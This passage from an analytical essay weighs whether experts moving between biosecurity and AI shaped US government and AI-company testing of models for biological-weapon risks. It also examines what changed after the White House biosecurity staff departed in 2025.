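| The mover's next job | The mover proposes it again without being asked | The mover does what the next employer advertised |

Matheny remembers his superiors having doubts about the forecasting tournaments, which is fairly good evidence that the tournaments depended on him. The evidence that Buchanan's White House post depended on him in the same way is weak, because CSET employed several people with similar views, and another finalist might have done much the same. For the AI companies, the missing evidence is mostly about finalists, whom employers almost never name. A researcher could fill part of this gap by asking unsuccessful candidates what they had proposed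 at interview.

People within an institution also disagree about what it should do. Suppose three managers at an AI company want outside review of biology papers and four don't, and the three persuade the company to hire a biologist whose arguments change the vote. The three chose the biologist for supporting outside review, but the biologist still caused the company to adopt it. If the three wrote the job advertisement, it would look as though the company already wanted outside review and only hired someone who agreed.

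### Testing that would have come anyway

Movers might also have mattered little because the demand for testing came from elsewhere. Governments already had agencies that watched for new ways of making weapons, and anyone who questioned a capable model could see that its answers included some dangerous biology. If both are true, testing would have started at about the same time even if nobody had moved between these fields.

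Several institutions acted without a known mover. Anthropic approached Gryphon about biological testing, and the nuclear weapons agency used its existing experts to test Claude. Trump's AI Action Plan warned that AI could create "new pathways" for making harmful pathogens, as Nextgov notes, though the administration had revoked Biden's AI order six months earlier. In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials, the administration told the NSA and two other bodies to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities.

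However, these cases are less independent of the movers than they look. The nuclear agency began its tests in 2024, after Biden had ordered the Energy Department to help evaluate advanced models, and RAND had helped draft that order. Officials writing the Action Plan in 2025 could draw on two years of public argument about AI and biology, some of it from RAND and CSET. The NSA's role is the clearest example of an independent cause, since the immediate reason for it was what a model could do, but it concerns cyberattacks, not biology. Rocco Casagrande's White House briefing, described by Bloomberg Law, shows that officials could hear about the biological danger from a contractor, although someone still had to bring it to their attention.

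Biodefense specialists also had reasons to put other threats first. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore (CGSR, 2026) reported from a workshop that technical barriers to biological weapons seem low and that nobody has a good explanation for why attackers have used these weapons so rarely. If lack of knowledge isn't holding most attackers back, a chatbot that supplies more knowledge is a less urgent threat. An agency that accepted this view could sensibly have waited for stronger evidence before paying for tests.

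That evidence came in about 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists on a troubleshooting test and Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices obtain weapons. If governments had waited for results like these, they might have started biological testing two years later than they did. Two years is a rough upper limit on the time people like Matheny and Alstott could have gained, and it is probably too high, because the companies had begun testing in 2023 and would have told officials what they found.

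The companies' early start also complicates the independent-demand argument. Claude 2 was too unreliable to be of much use to a weapon-maker, so its abilities alone didn't force Anthropic to spend money on virologists. The company's leaders, who had come from AI research, were worried about what later models would do, which helps explain the tests without crediting movers. But somebody still had to take the risk seriously before it was obvious from the models.

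### The White House after its biosecurity staff left

The loss of White House biosecurity staff in 2025 was close enough to a natural experiment to be useful. A natural experiment is an event outside a researcher's control that changes one thing and leaves similar things unchanged.

As many as 30 staff worked on the subject under Biden, according to the Atlantic Council. Perhaps half of them belonged to the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which had 15 employees at its peak in 2024. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office was empty from mid-2025, after the Biden staff had left and Gerald Parker had resigned. In early July 2026 the administration put Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, in charge of the office. It also reappointed Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist, to the NSC. Former officials praised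 both choices, but one said nobody could run the office as "an army of one".

#### What slowed down and what continued

If the government's work on AI and biology had depended on these officials, it should have faltered when they left. Two biosecurity policies did run very late. Trump's order of May 2025 gave OSTP deadlines of 90 to 180 days for new rules on DNA screening and dangerous research. The research policy appeared in July 2026, at least eight months after the last deadline, and the screening policy in November. A former official told NOTUS that the people working on the research rules at the NSC and OSTP "keep turning over". Turnover is a plausible explanation for the delay, because such policies need several departments to agree and someone to keep pressing them, though former officials are likely to think well of their old offices.

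Most of the testing continued. CAISI kept its biological work and selected Signature Science to write new tests in October 2025. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with novices that summer, and Los Alamos published its own trial in December. Anthropic put stronger protections on its models. None of this depended on daily instructions from the White House, and much of it happened outside government.

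A political decision ended Biden's reporting rules for AI models, and a fully staffed biosecurity office would probably not have prevented it.

The White House was thinly staffed, but its research policy still addresses AI. The ban on federal funding applies if scientists use a computer to design one of the enhanced pathogens the policy covers and then plan to make it. If they only design it, the policy doesn't prohibit the work unless an "entity of concern" is involved. OSTP is also to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

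The line between designing and making is easy to defend, since a sequence on a computer can't infect anyone and a ban on designing could stop much useful research. But a design can be stolen or copied, which is why biologists sometimes withhold methods from publication. More staff with experience in both fields might have argued for some control on the riskiest designs, or they might equally have accepted the exemption and asked for the monitoring group, as the administration did.

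#### Where the people went

Some of the expertise moved to other institutions. Byron Cohen, who had advised the pandemic office on research oversight, went to DARPA's biological technologies office and then to RAND, according to *Byron Cohen*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Cohen's subjects at DARPA included the risk that AI would give people more help with biological weapons, and Cohen assesses similar risks at RAND. The profile has no dates, so it doesn't show whether Cohen left the White House because of the cuts.

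Cohen moved from biosecurity into AI safety, though DARPA may already have wanted advice on AI when it took Cohen on. Open Philanthropy had funded both MATS and RAND, so a common cause is possible here too. RAND had money for biosecurity research and for training people, and would probably have hired someone with that background.

Beth Cameron also kept working on the subject outside government. She contributed to a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, on securing the United States as biology merges with other technologies. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the project, had been Biden's homeland security adviser. Experts like these can keep writing and advising, but a think tank can't order two departments to settle a disagreement. Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington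 is weakening it* (2026) called for rebuilding expertise inside government.

#### What else changed

The comparison suggests that White House staff mattered more for rules that several departments had to agree on than for tests that one company or agency could run. But other things changed at the same time. A new president had different priorities and had cut staff across the NSC, including people who did not work on biology. Officials also had to deal with measles, hantavirus and a very large Ebola outbreak, any of which could have delayed a policy on DNA orders. The AI models became much stronger, so companies had more reason to test them whether or not anyone in Washington asked them to.

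The people who left were also mostly biosecurity officials, and few of them are known to have moved between fields. Their absence therefore tests the broader question of whether biosecurity expertise in the White House matters, rather than whether movers do. Both delayed policies were mainly about biology and only secondarily about AI. The policy on dangerous laboratory research was late even though it hardly depended on AI expertise, so a shortage of people who understood both biology and AI can't be the main reason for that delay.

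Other officials must have written most of the research policy, because it had been due since 2025 and came out within weeks of Brenner's and Idowu's appointments. The two could have helped to get it finished.
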